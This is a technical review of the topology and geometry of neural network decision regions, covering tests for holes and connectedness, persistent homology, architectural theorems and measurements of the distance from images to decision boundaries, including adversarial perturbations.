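Filling every loop is evidence that a region has no holes only if the test would fail on a loop around a hole. Swaminathan and Akgün checked this with an artificial class region in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A point is in the region if its first two coordinates lie in a ring, and the other 3,070 can take any value. One test loop went around the hole, and another stayed within a sector of the ring.

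The program left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was 12, 4, 1 or 0.5 grey levels. When the radius was 0.25, 0.1 or 0.05, it filled the loop and missed the hole. Since $\tau$ was 0.5, the program detected holes with a radius of at least $\tau$ and missed those with a radius of at most $\tau/2$. Swaminathan and Akgün did not test radii in between.

This happens because any surface that fills the loop must have a patch whose corners surround the centre of the hole in the first two coordinates. Each corner has the right label, so it is at least one hole radius from the centre, and two of the corners must therefore be at least $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ radii apart. If the radius equals $\tau$, the patch is at least $1.73\tau$ across, which is too large for the program to accept on size alone. With a radius of half $\tau$, the patch can be as small as $0.87\tau$ across,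 which is small enough for the program to accept without checking its interior.

In the control, the program reported success even for the loop around the largest hole, although 14,732 patches of the surface it returned had reached the limit on splitting. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs to check for such patches before counting a loop as filled. None of the 6,000 ImageNet surfaces had such patches. With the same check, the program left 643 of 1,520 loops unresolved on networks with random weights, so it does not fill every loop in a real network.

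Swaminathan and Akgün describe their results as consistent with simply connected regions "at the tested resolution". The results cover the 6,000 loops they tested, at the points they checked. They do not rule out holes too narrow for the mesh to detect, or wider holes that none of the loops went around. In the control, the loop in the sector passed with a single patch every time, even though the region had a hole. Each ImageNet region had only one such loop in the main experiment, with four images as its corners, so the test would have missed a hole far from those images.

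### Counting holes from a sample of points

Another method, persistent homology, detects holes in the shape of a whole sample of points. It describes a shape by its Betti numbers: $\beta_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of independent unfilled loops, and $\beta_2$ the number of enclosed cavities. The surface of an inner tube has $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. One of its two loops runs the long way round the tube and the other runs around its cross-section. Homology counts a loop as filled if it bounds any surface, even one with a handle, whereas every loop in a simply connected region must bound a disc. A region with $\beta_1 = 0$ may therefore still fail to be simply connected.

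A finite set of points has no loops, so the usual method is to join every two points that are closer than some distance $\varepsilon$, fill in every triangle whose corners are all joined, do the same in higher dimensions, and track the Betti numbers as $\varepsilon$ grows. For 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at $\varepsilon \approx 0.52$, when each point connects to its neighbours. It disappears at $\varepsilon \approx 1.73$, when the triangles become large enough to cover the centre. A loop that lasts over a long range of distances probably reflects the underlying shape, while a short-lived one is more likely to be an accident of sampling.

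*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) adapted the method to the boundary between two classes. The adapted method first joins each point only to nearby points of the other class, then joins points of the same class that share such a neighbour. Points deep inside a class stay isolated, so the resulting shape follows the boundary. One version uses the same joining distance everywhere, and another adapts the distance to how densely the points lie. On artificial data whose boundary had the topology of 25 separate circles, both versions found all 25 loops. The adaptive version found them at about the same scale, while the fixed version found them in five groups at different scales, which makes it hard to decide which loops are noise.

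They then trained a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes in each of three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. They computed $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from the classifiers' predicted labels for test images, about 1,000 per class, and added up the values over a range of scales. The total measures complexity and is not a count of the holes in the boundary. For the classifier that separates 0s from 4s, it was 479, of which loops contributed 91.

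The purpose was to choose a pretrained classifier for new data, in this example handwritten 0s and 4s. The classifier for 0s and 9s had a total of 525, close to that of the new data, and was 96.08 per cent accurate on them. The classifier for 0s and 5s had a total of 1,058 and was 63.41 per cent accurate. On average, classifiers whose totals were close to that of the new data did better in all three collections. Here, however, the resemblance between handwritten 4s and 9s could explain the result without topology.

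Even a correct Betti number for the boundary would not show whether the region has a hole. A disc has no hole, but its boundary is a circle, which has $\beta_1 = 1$.

### Too few points in too many dimensions

Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that their method recovers the topology of a boundary if the sample is dense enough. The required density depends on a length $R$, which is small if the boundary bends sharply or two parts of it come close together. For a circle, $R$ is the radius. The samples of one class must come within $(\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{8})R \approx 0.17R$ of every point on the boundary, and the other class must also cover the boundary closely. About 19 well-placed points per class are enough for a circle. A ten-dimensional sphere requires more than 300 million, and the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions.

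The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller sample may give the right answer, but without a guarantee. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, warns that the method may need very large samples. Sharp bends reduce $R$, so the condition then requires an even larger sample. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU Neural Networks*, points out that persistent homology may give wrong results where the boundary is strongly curved, and that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples in the same places.

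*Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) finds that the sample size needed to find the holes in a shape often does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. This helps when the shape has few dimensions, like a circle in a space with thousands of coordinates. A decision boundary has only one dimension fewer than the input space, so the result helps little unless one studies a low-dimensional part of the boundary.

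Noise in many dimensions can prevent persistent homology from detecting even a circle. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise puts close neighbours on the circle about $0.25\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 2.5$ apart, which is more than the circle's diameter. Opposite points end up about 3.2 apart, and the method can no longer pick out the loop. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, prove that the results become unreliable in general when the number of noisy dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed.

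Damrich and colleagues recover the circle by measuring distance through random walks between neighbouring points, which takes many routes into account. Hiraoka and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions, but Damrich and colleagues object that this requires knowing the true number of dimensions in advance. Both methods assume that noise hides a simple shape, and neither supplies the missing samples along a boundary that itself has thousands of dimensions.

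*Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of labels required. Its algorithm looks for pairs of points with different labels and repeatedly queries the label of a point halfway between them, which concentrates the labelled points near the boundary. This saves work when people have to provide the labels. A trained classifier can label any input with very little computation, so the main difficulty there is still covering the boundary densely enough.

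### Cavities of higher dimension

A region can be simply connected and still have a cavity. For example, three-dimensional space with one point removed is simply connected, but a sphere around the missing point cannot shrink to a point within the space. Neither method tests the image classifiers discussed so far for cavities. Swaminathan and Akgün fill loops, and a cavity test would have to fill spheres. Ramamurthy and colleagues compute only $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. *HOLE* (2025), which applies persistent homology to the activations inside networks, deliberately computes only $\beta_0$.

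Masden's algorithm computes the Betti numbers of a decision boundary exactly, in every dimension, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks. It locates the corners of the flat-sided cells into which the network divides its input space, then uses them to work out how the cells fit together. But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. Masden's experiments used networks with two to four inputs and random weights, and most of their boundaries had a single piece that extended to infinity.

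For larger networks, Masden suggests studying low-dimensional slices of the boundary. But a hole in a slice isn't necessarily a hole in the region. For example, a horizontal cut through the side of a bowl is a ring, but a loop around that ring can slide down the bowl and shrink to a point at the bottom.

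## How to judge what connectedness shows about a trained network

The searches for paths and loops succeeded on nearly every trained image network, but training may have little to do with this. A space with thousands of dimensions has so many ways around an obstacle that regions might be connected in any network, and some architectures can only produce connected regions. Researchers can separate these explanations by running the same tests on networks with random weights or by working out which shapes an architecture allows.

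### A conjecture about untrained networks

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that connectedness is mainly a geometric effect of high dimension. They justify it for a network with random weights and a single output between 0 and 1. If two random inputs have nearly equal outputs, there should almost always be a path between them along which the output stays within a small distance $\delta$ of a fixed value. The probability that no such path exists should shrink exponentially as the input dimension $d$ grows.

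Their argument has four steps:

1. A small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. They prove this for fully connected networks whose activation functions have a bounded slope. Each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so the whole network can too.
2. Divide the output range into overlapping intervals of length $\delta$, and divide the input space into cubes so small that the outputs from any one cube fit into one interval. Step 1 guarantees that such cubes exist.
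3. Look for a chain of touching cubes with the same interval that leads from one input to the other. Along any path through this chain, the output stays within the interval. This step is also sound.
4. Assume that each cube gets its interval at random, independently of all the others. The existence of a chain is then a standard question in percolation theory, which began as a model of porous materials. From here on, the argument is a sketch.

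Percolation theory describes what happens when we colour each cell of a grid at random with probability $p$. On a flat grid, the coloured cells form small separate clusters if $p$ is below about 0.59, and one cluster extends across the whole grid if $p$ is above that threshold. The threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because each cell has more neighbours. In 3,072 dimensions, a cell shares a face with 6,144 neighbours, so about 61 of them are coloured even when $p = 0.01$.

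Let $P$ be the probability that a given cube touches or belongs to the large cluster. Vrabel and colleagues count $d$ neighbours per cube and treat them as independent. The cube misses the cluster only if every neighbour has the wrong interval or misses it too:

$$1 - P = (1 - pP)^d.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 50 dimensions, the only solution is $P = 0$, so there is no large cluster. With 300 dimensions, $P$ is about 0.94, and with 3,072 dimensions only about four cubes in 100 trillion are outside the cluster.

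Step 4 is the weak point because it treats the cubes' output intervals as independent. Two touching cubes share a face, and the outputs on that face lie in both intervals, so the intervals must overlap. If they were independent, the output could jump from nearly 0 in one cube to nearly 1 in the next, which step 1 rules out. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic, so they call the result a conjecture. They expect the real correlations to help, since nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

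But positive correlation alone does not guarantee connectedness. Suppose the output depends only on the first pixel value and rises and falls several times as that value increases. Neighbouring inputs then have very similar outputs, but the inputs with an output near 0.3 form parallel slabs with no path between them. A random network is unlikely to ignore all but one pixel value, but a proof would have to exclude such cases. It would also have to cover more than one output, an extension that Vrabel and colleagues call straightforward but do not carry out. Even then, the proof would apply only to networks before training.

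### A path in an untrained network

Vrabel and colleagues also looked for a path in an untrained ResNet18, an 18-layer network they adapted to CIFAR-10-sized images. An untrained network has no natural examples of its classes, so they started from random noise and adjusted it until the loss for a chosen label fell below 0.0005. They made two such inputs for the same label and applied the procedure for lowering loss barriers to the path between them. After the first round, a barrier remained on each half of the path. After the second, the path had four straight pieces, and the loss was below 0.001 throughout.

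They show the loss curves for only this pair. A path between two inputs is consistent with the conjecture, but it cannot show that almost all pairs have one. They also tried GoogLeNet, but the optimisation failed to produce low-loss inputs to connect. They suspect that the input had too many dimensions. The conjecture is therefore untested in 150,528 dimensions, where it predicts the fewest failures.

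The result still weakens connectedness as evidence of learning. If an untrained network can have a low-loss path between two unrelated patterns of noise, finding such a path in a trained network is not by itself evidence that training created it.

### Trained and random networks on the same test

Swaminathan and Akgün used their loop-filling program for a larger comparison. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 twice, from different random weights, and reached test accuracies of about 68 per cent. For each class, they took six images and formed ten loops, each with four of the images as corners. They did the same with two untrained networks with random weights, after adjusting the scores. For these networks, they left out about a quarter of the classes, which had fewer than six suitable images.

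| Network | Loops filled | Median patches | Median repairs | Share of first patch with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first | 1,000 of 1,000 | 7,960 | 5,239 | 84% |
| Trained, second | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8,482 | 5,535 | 81% |
| Random, first | 394 of 770 | 64,564 | 54,820 | 6% |
| Random, second | 483 of 750 | 60,690 | 50,218 | 7% |

The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. The median mesh in the random networks had about 7.5 times as many patches as in the trained networks and needed nearly ten times as many repairs. These medians include the loops the program did not fill. For those loops, the patch count is the number reached when the program stopped, not the number a complete surface would have needed.

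The last column of the table describes the simple blend of the four corner images that the program starts with. It is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on repairs or on the limit on splitting. Most of this blend had the same label as the corners in the trained networks, while nearly all of it had other labels in the random networks.

### Why the adjusted scores limit the comparison

Without an adjustment, there would have been almost nothing to compare. One of the random networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so every other label lacked the images needed for a loop. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore computed the average of each label's score over the test images and subtracted it before choosing the highest score:

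$$f_{\text{adj}}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k \,[g_k(x) - \mu_k],$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the original score of label $k$ and $\mu_k$ is its average.

Suppose a random network has two labels. Label A's score averages 5.0 and label B's averages 4.0, and each varies by about 0.1 from image to image, so the network assigns label A to every image. Subtracting each label's average from its score makes both scores vary around zero, and the network then assigns each label to about half of the images. The boundary now runs through the middle of the data, where a difference of a few hundredths decides the label. This boundary might well be intricate, even though the original network had no boundary near these images.

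The adjusted network is therefore a different classifier from the original random one, with different class regions. Swaminathan and Akgün adjusted only the random networks, so the trained and random networks differ in more than training. They acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

The choice of random network can reverse the result. Swaminathan and Akgün also tried two unadjusted random networks on ImageNet, and these put 97.7 and 98.1 per cent of their predictions into one class. Each supplied a single loop, and the program accepted its first patch without splitting it. Training appears to make regions more complicated when trained networks are compared with these two, but simpler when they are compared with the adjusted ones. Subtracting the average scores in the trained networks too, and then filling the loops again, would be a useful check.

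### Architectures that force regions to be connected

In some networks, every class region is connected whatever the weights are. Nguyen and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than the input has coordinates.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, which here means that none of its units computes a weighted sum that the others already determine.
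- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and it can take any real value.

The leaky ReLU, $\max(t, \alpha t)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, meets the third condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not because it is zero for every negative number. For networks with a single hidden layer, the activation function doesn't have to take every real value, so the theorem also covers functions such as the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

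The proof works backwards from the last feature space, where every class region is convex and therefore connected. Under the three conditions, each layer can produce every point in its feature space, and the inputs that produce any one point form a flat subspace. So if a region is connected after a layer, the set of inputs that the layer maps into it is also connected. Repeating this step for each layer shows that the class regions in pixel space are connected.

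The proof does not assume that the network has been trained, and almost any random choice of weights satisfies its full-rank condition. Connected regions in a network of this kind are therefore no evidence of what the network has learned.

The conditions are hard to relax. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network that meets the other two conditions but has a class region in two pieces. They also trained leaky ReLU networks on two-dimensional data in which one class formed separate groups. With two hidden units the regions were connected, as the theorem requires, but with three they could be disconnected.

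Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder prove a weaker result that covers the ordinary ReLU, in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*. They assume that no layer has more units than the input has coordinates, and that the activation function is either the ReLU or continuous and strictly monotonic. Every connected piece of a class region then extends to infinity, so other classes cannot surround it. Enclosing a point in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d + 1$ flat surfaces (three lines in a plane, for example), which is more than such a narrow network can combine.

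They illustrated the limit with points on two concentric spheres in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, where the inner sphere's class region has to be bounded. They trained each of 24 network designs 100 times. Networks with layers only as wide as the input never classified every test point correctly, but some networks with one extra unit per layer did.

Neither theorem guarantees connected regions once we restrict the input to a bounded box, such as the set of valid pixel values. Two parts of a region inside the box may be connected only by paths that go outside it. Beise and colleagues give an example in a square, using a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two units, and note that it also works with the leaky ReLU. A network can therefore meet all three of Nguyen and colleagues' conditions and still have a class region that is disconnected within the set of valid images.

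### Ordinary image networks are too wide for the theorems

A convolutional layer computes many features at each position in the image, so it usually has far more units than the image has coordinates. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, report that the widest layer has at least 3 million units in VGG and at least 800,000 in GoogLeNet and ResNet, compared with 150,528 input coordinates for these ImageNet networks. The small CIFAR-100 network of Swaminathan and Akgün also exceeds the limit, with $32 \times 32 \times 64 = 65{,}536$ units in its first layer for 3,072 input coordinates.

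The theorems do not rule out disconnected class regions in VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, so the width of these networks does not explain why path searches on them succeeded. Width may also matter little on real data. Beise and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and found that layers with far fewer than 784 units, the number of pixels, were enough to classify every training image correctly.

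Where the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues applies, a network can connect parts of a class region that should be separate. They rotated a single handwritten 1 and trained a network with 784 hidden units to separate small rotations from large ones. The first class contained rotations between −5 and 5 degrees. The second contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, so its images formed two separate groups. The network classified all the training images correctly, but by the theorem its region for the second class had to be connected. Nguyen and colleagues found a path between the two groups that passed through an adversarial example, a nearly upright 1 that the network put in the second class with high confidence.

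"Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions" concludes that a network should have at least one layer wider than its input, so that it can learn disconnected class regions and avoid paths from photographs to adversarial examples. But a wide layer only makes disconnected regions possible. The wide ImageNet networks also had such paths, even though their architecture didn't require them.

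### Language models with fragmented regions

Some models do appear to have fragmented class regions. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave language models a list of labelled points in the prompt and asked for the label of a new point. Each point had two numerical coordinates and one of two labels. The models had to infer the rule from the examples without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Zhao and colleagues asked for the label at every point of a 50 by 50 grid and coloured each point by the model's answer.

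In one task, a straight line separated the two classes. Standard methods such as support vector machines found a smooth boundary, but the language models produced irregular patches of both labels, even with 128 examples. This happened with open models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and with GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

More examples raised the accuracy on new points but did not make the boundary smoother. Reordering the same 32 examples, renaming the labels, or storing the model's weights with less precision also moved the boundary. A model can therefore classify most points correctly even though its class regions look fragmented.

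The pictures are more direct evidence than a slice through image space. With the examples fixed, only the two coordinates vary, so the patches cannot meet in some other dimension. A thin bridge could still run between grid points, since the grid has only 50 points per side. Coordinates written as text are also discrete, so a continuous path is less natural here than for pixel values.

### Islands in a slice

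For image classifiers, a picture of this kind can show only a small part of the input space. A common choice is the plane through three images $a$, $b$ and $c$, which consists of the points

$$a + s(b - a) + t(c - a)$$

for all values of $s$ and $t$. Colouring each point by its predicted label gives a map of the class regions in that plane. If two points lie in one connected patch on the map, they are connected in the input space too, apart from any errors between sampled points. But two separate patches do not have to be separate regions.

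Two islands that look separate in a plane may be connected outside it. If we cut a U-shaped pipe across both arms, the cut surface consists of two separate rings, although the pipe is in one piece, because the arms join at the bend, outside the plane of the cut. A plane in a space of 150,528 dimensions leaves out 150,526 directions in which two islands could be connected. Swaminathan and Akgün similarly note that a network trained on full images may bridge a hole outside the plane in which it appears.

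The path connecting two patches on a map can run very close to the map's plane. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found around other class regions typically shifted sideways by only about half a grey level per coordinate. Two patches that look far apart on a map may therefore be connected by images that a viewer could not tell apart from those on the map.

Wrong labels in the training data can also produce islands. If a network has learned to reproduce the wrong label of a training picture, that picture and its immediate surroundings belong to the wrong class region. On a map, they may appear as a small island inside the correct class. A path search that is free to leave the map's plane can find a path from the island to another image with the same predicted label, which shows that the two are connected.

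### The existence of a path or its simplicity

The simplicity of a path between two inputs distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than its existence does. The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment by Vrabel and colleagues, who tracked loss barriers in a ResNet18 during training. At each stage, they generated five pairs of low-loss inputs for each of ten labels and measured the loss along the straight line between each pair. The average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off, while the barriers came to vary more from pair to pair.

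This comparison avoids the problem of adjusted scores, because the network kept its own scores throughout. The inputs were artificial at every stage, so the fall does not come from replacing noise with photographs. However, each stage had its own inputs, and barriers also depend on the loss at the two ends. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, but they call this explanation speculative.

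Swaminathan and Akgün filled one loop per class at four stages of training and found no steady trend.

| Epoch | Accuracy, first network | Median patches, first network | Accuracy, second network | Median patches, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25,942 | 25% | 23,499 |
| 3 | 42% | 6,483 | 43% | 16,180 |
| 10 | 55% | 15,105 | 57% | 9,720 |
| 30 | 68% | 15,987 | 68% | 18,082 |

Both networks needed the most patches after the first epoch. After that, the number rose and fell while accuracy kept improving, so a simpler surface does not indicate a more accurate network. The saved data do not include how many of these loops reached the splitting limit, which makes the individual figures less reliable.

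Experiments on the language models provide separate evidence that training can simplify class regions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks and tested it on new ones. The boundaries became smoother when fine-tuning changed the attention layers or the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, but much less when it changed only the final layer. Fine-tuning on the 128 examples of a single task did not make the boundaries smoother.

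Simple paths between images with the same label are informative only if the network distinguishes between images. A random network that gives almost every image the same label has the simplest paths, because the straight line between two images rarely leaves the region. A fair comparison therefore uses the same architecture before and after training, reports how the labels are distributed each time, and measures the barriers or bends on paths between inputs of the same kind.

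## How to measure how close the boundary is, and in how many directions

The distance from an image to the boundary is the length of its minimal perturbation, the shortest one that changes its label. For a deep network, researchers can only estimate this distance. They search for perturbations that change the label and keep the shortest they find.

### Approximating the minimal perturbation

If the logit difference between two labels is linear, $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary between them is flat. The shortest path from $x$ to the boundary is parallel to $w$ and has length exactly $|F(x)| / \|w\|$. For example, if the logits differ by 3 and $\|w\| = 30$, the boundary is 0.1 away.

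DeepFool, the method that Swaminathan and Akgün adapted for their repairs, applies this formula repeatedly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe the procedure:

1. At the current point, compute the logit difference between the original label and every other label, along with its gradient.
2. Treat each difference as linear, and use the formula to estimate the distance to each boundary.
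3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat until the label changes. Lengthen the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

Suppose the input is a single number, the logit difference is $F(x) = 1 - x^2$, and we start at $x = 0.5$. The boundary is at $x = 1$, which is 0.5 away. At the start, $F$ is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so the first step has length 0.75 and ends at 1.25. The label has changed, so the procedure stops with a distance estimate that is 50 per cent too large. Here we could correct the error by moving back along the line until the label changes again. In thousands of dimensions the direction can also be wrong, and moving back along the same line does not correct that.

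Penalised optimisation treats the search as a trade-off between changing the label and keeping the change small. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, look for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x + \delta)} + c\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. The first term falls as the network becomes less confident in that label, and the second grows with the size of the change. A binary search chooses the weight $c$. The result must have a different label, and all its pixel values must lie between 0 and 1.

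All these methods give upper bounds on the true distance. If a change of length $t$ alters the label, the boundary is at most $t$ away, because the line from the original image to the altered one crosses it. But the search may have missed a shorter change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation because it is greedy: it takes the best step at each point without looking ahead.

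"DeepFool" compares its method with the fast gradient sign method and the penalised method of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image vector, averaged over images.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Penalised method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
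| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not reported | 0.047 |

For GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method makes the boundary look about 25 times further away than DeepFool does. Part of the gap arises because the fast gradient sign test used one step size for every image, large enough to make the network mislabel 90 per cent of them. All three figures in each row are upper bounds, so the smallest is the best estimate. If the search works worse on one network than on another, comparing them can mislead, because the first network's boundary will seem more distant.

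If the predicted label's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $M$, and no difference between logits can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then $M/L$ is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

### Random directions and random subspaces

Random noise usually has to be much larger than a minimal perturbation to change a label. To see why, suppose the boundary is flat and at distance $r$ from the image, and let $n$ be the direction of the shortest route to it. A step of length $t$ in another direction $v$ brings the image closer to the boundary by only $t\,(v \cdot n)$, where $v$ and $n$ both have length 1. If we allow steps both ways along $v$, the image reaches the boundary at

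$$t = \frac{r}{|v \cdot n|}.$$

The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. We can rotate the axes so that $v \cdot n$ is one of these coordinates, which makes its typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The distance along a random direction is therefore roughly $r\sqrt{d}$.

For a CIFAR-10 image with $r = 0.1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this gives $0.1 \times 55.4 \approx 5.5$. The shortest perturbation changes each coordinate by about half a grey level on average, while the random one changes each by about 25 levels. The estimate is only a rough guide to any single direction, since about a third of random lines meet the boundary within 5.5 and half meet it only beyond 8.2.

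Now suppose we choose $m$ random directions and look for the nearest boundary point that we can reach by combining them. The best direction is the projection of $n$ onto the subspace they span, that is, the part of $n$ that lies in the subspace. Its squared length averages $m/d$, so the boundary within the subspace is at a distance of roughly

$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

With $m = 50$, this is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072/50} \approx 0.8$. Choosing 50 random directions thus reduces the distance from about 5.5 to 0.8, although they span under 2 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions.

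In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove both estimates for linear classifiers, with error bounds that tighten as $m$ grows. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the $\sqrt{d}$ result to other kinds of random noise.

The 2016 proof covers curved boundaries only if they bend gently. It measures the bending by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at the sharpest bend. With $r = 0.1$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 50$, this radius must be at least 58 for the bounds to hold with 80 per cent probability. The longest diagonal of the box of valid CIFAR-10 images is only about 55, so the condition is very strict. The estimate can still be accurate when the condition isn't met.

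Fawzi and colleagues tested the estimate on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, using a separate random subspace for each image. The subspaces had between a quarter and a hundredth of the full number of dimensions. On average, the measured distance within the subspace was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the estimate. The distances in the subspace and in the full space both came from approximate searches, so this comparison would not reveal an error that lengthened both by the same factor.

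They also built perturbations by combining only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. One combination changed a photograph's label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the image. The subspace spanned by these patterns was not random, so the proof does not cover it, but it had the small fraction of dimensions that the estimate predicts is enough for such a change.

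Random noise is a poor way to measure distance to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 classifier can give most images the same label after noise of length 2 is added, even if the boundary is only 0.1 from each image.

### Fifty close directions for each image

Paiton and colleagues searched for directions in which the boundary is close, instead of drawing directions at random. For each image, they found a short perturbation that changed the classifier's label, then the shortest they could find at right angles to it, then another at right angles to both, and so on, stopping at 50. They found all 50 for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. The classifier had labelled all the unperturbed images correctly.

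The table compares two ResNet-50 networks. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, here with perturbations of length 0.5. For each network, the table gives the percentage of images that keep the correct label after a step of a given length in the first or tenth direction.

| Length of step | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, first | Adversarial, tenth |
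|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 95.25 | 90.83 | 90.83 |
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 83.82 | 86.29 | 90.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.40 | 87.20 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.72 | 17.26 |

The percentages look more precise than they are. Each equals the share of the 100 images that kept their label, multiplied by the network's accuracy on unaltered images. So 1.91 per cent means that two images kept their label, and 10.48 per cent means that eleven did.

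A step of length 0.25 changes each coordinate by a little over one grey level on average. For the network with ordinary training, a step of this length changes the label of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. At length 0.5, a step in any of the ten directions changes the label of every image.

Adversarial training moves the boundary further away in all ten directions. A perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction changes no labels, and one of length 0.5 changes only four. At length 2, the results closely resemble those for the naturally trained network at length 0.25, with nearly all labels changed in the first direction and most in the tenth. The adversarially trained network's boundary is several times further away, but still about equally far in many directions.

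The results were similar for a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. Its naturally trained version had almost the same distances as the ResNet-50, while its adversarially trained version had somewhat larger ones. The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture did.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary between these directions. In each subspace, they drew 100 random combinations of the directions and used a binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as the number of dimensions increased, mostly over the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between two of the close directions than along either of them.

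Slow growth can also occur when the boundary is flat, so it does not by itself show that the boundary wraps around the image. If an $m$-dimensional subspace contains the shortest route to a flat boundary, of length $r$, a random direction in that subspace meets the boundary at a distance of roughly $r\sqrt{m}$. This distance grows more slowly than $m$, and it grows fastest when $m$ is small.

Many of the random directions also leave the range of valid pixel values before they reach the boundary. Paiton and colleagues excluded these, which made up as much as 60 per cent of the directions for the naturally trained network and 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The boundary tends to be farthest away in the excluded directions, so the average distances are probably too low.

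The 50 directions themselves do not have this problem, because the search allowed only valid pixel values. But each was the best the search could find at right angles to the earlier ones, so a different first choice could have led to a different set. All 50 distances are upper bounds. The search stopped at 50 directions, so there may be many more close ones.

On MNIST, unlike on CIFAR-10, the later directions changed far fewer labels than the first. The first direction at length 2 left 1.77 per cent of images with the correct label, about the same as on CIFAR-10 at length 0.25. The fifth direction left 83.54 per cent and the tenth 93.55 per cent, compared with 7.62 and 10.48 per cent on CIFAR-10. For more than 95 per cent of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions of any length.

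Paiton and colleagues suggest that the search is harder on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so each can change in only one direction. MNIST images may therefore have fewer close directions, or the search may have missed some. The MNIST results varied little between five separately trained networks, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for a large subspace with a close boundary comes mainly from 100 CIFAR-10 images.

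### Isolated pockets or broad subspaces

These measurements bear on an older disagreement about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier makes no errors in a random test, even though errors lie arbitrarily close to every number. They ask why training would produce such a rule.

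The comparison cannot literally hold for an ordinary network. The network's scores change continuously with the input, so if a wrong label has the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score in a small ball around that point. Adversarial examples could still lie in many small, separate regions.

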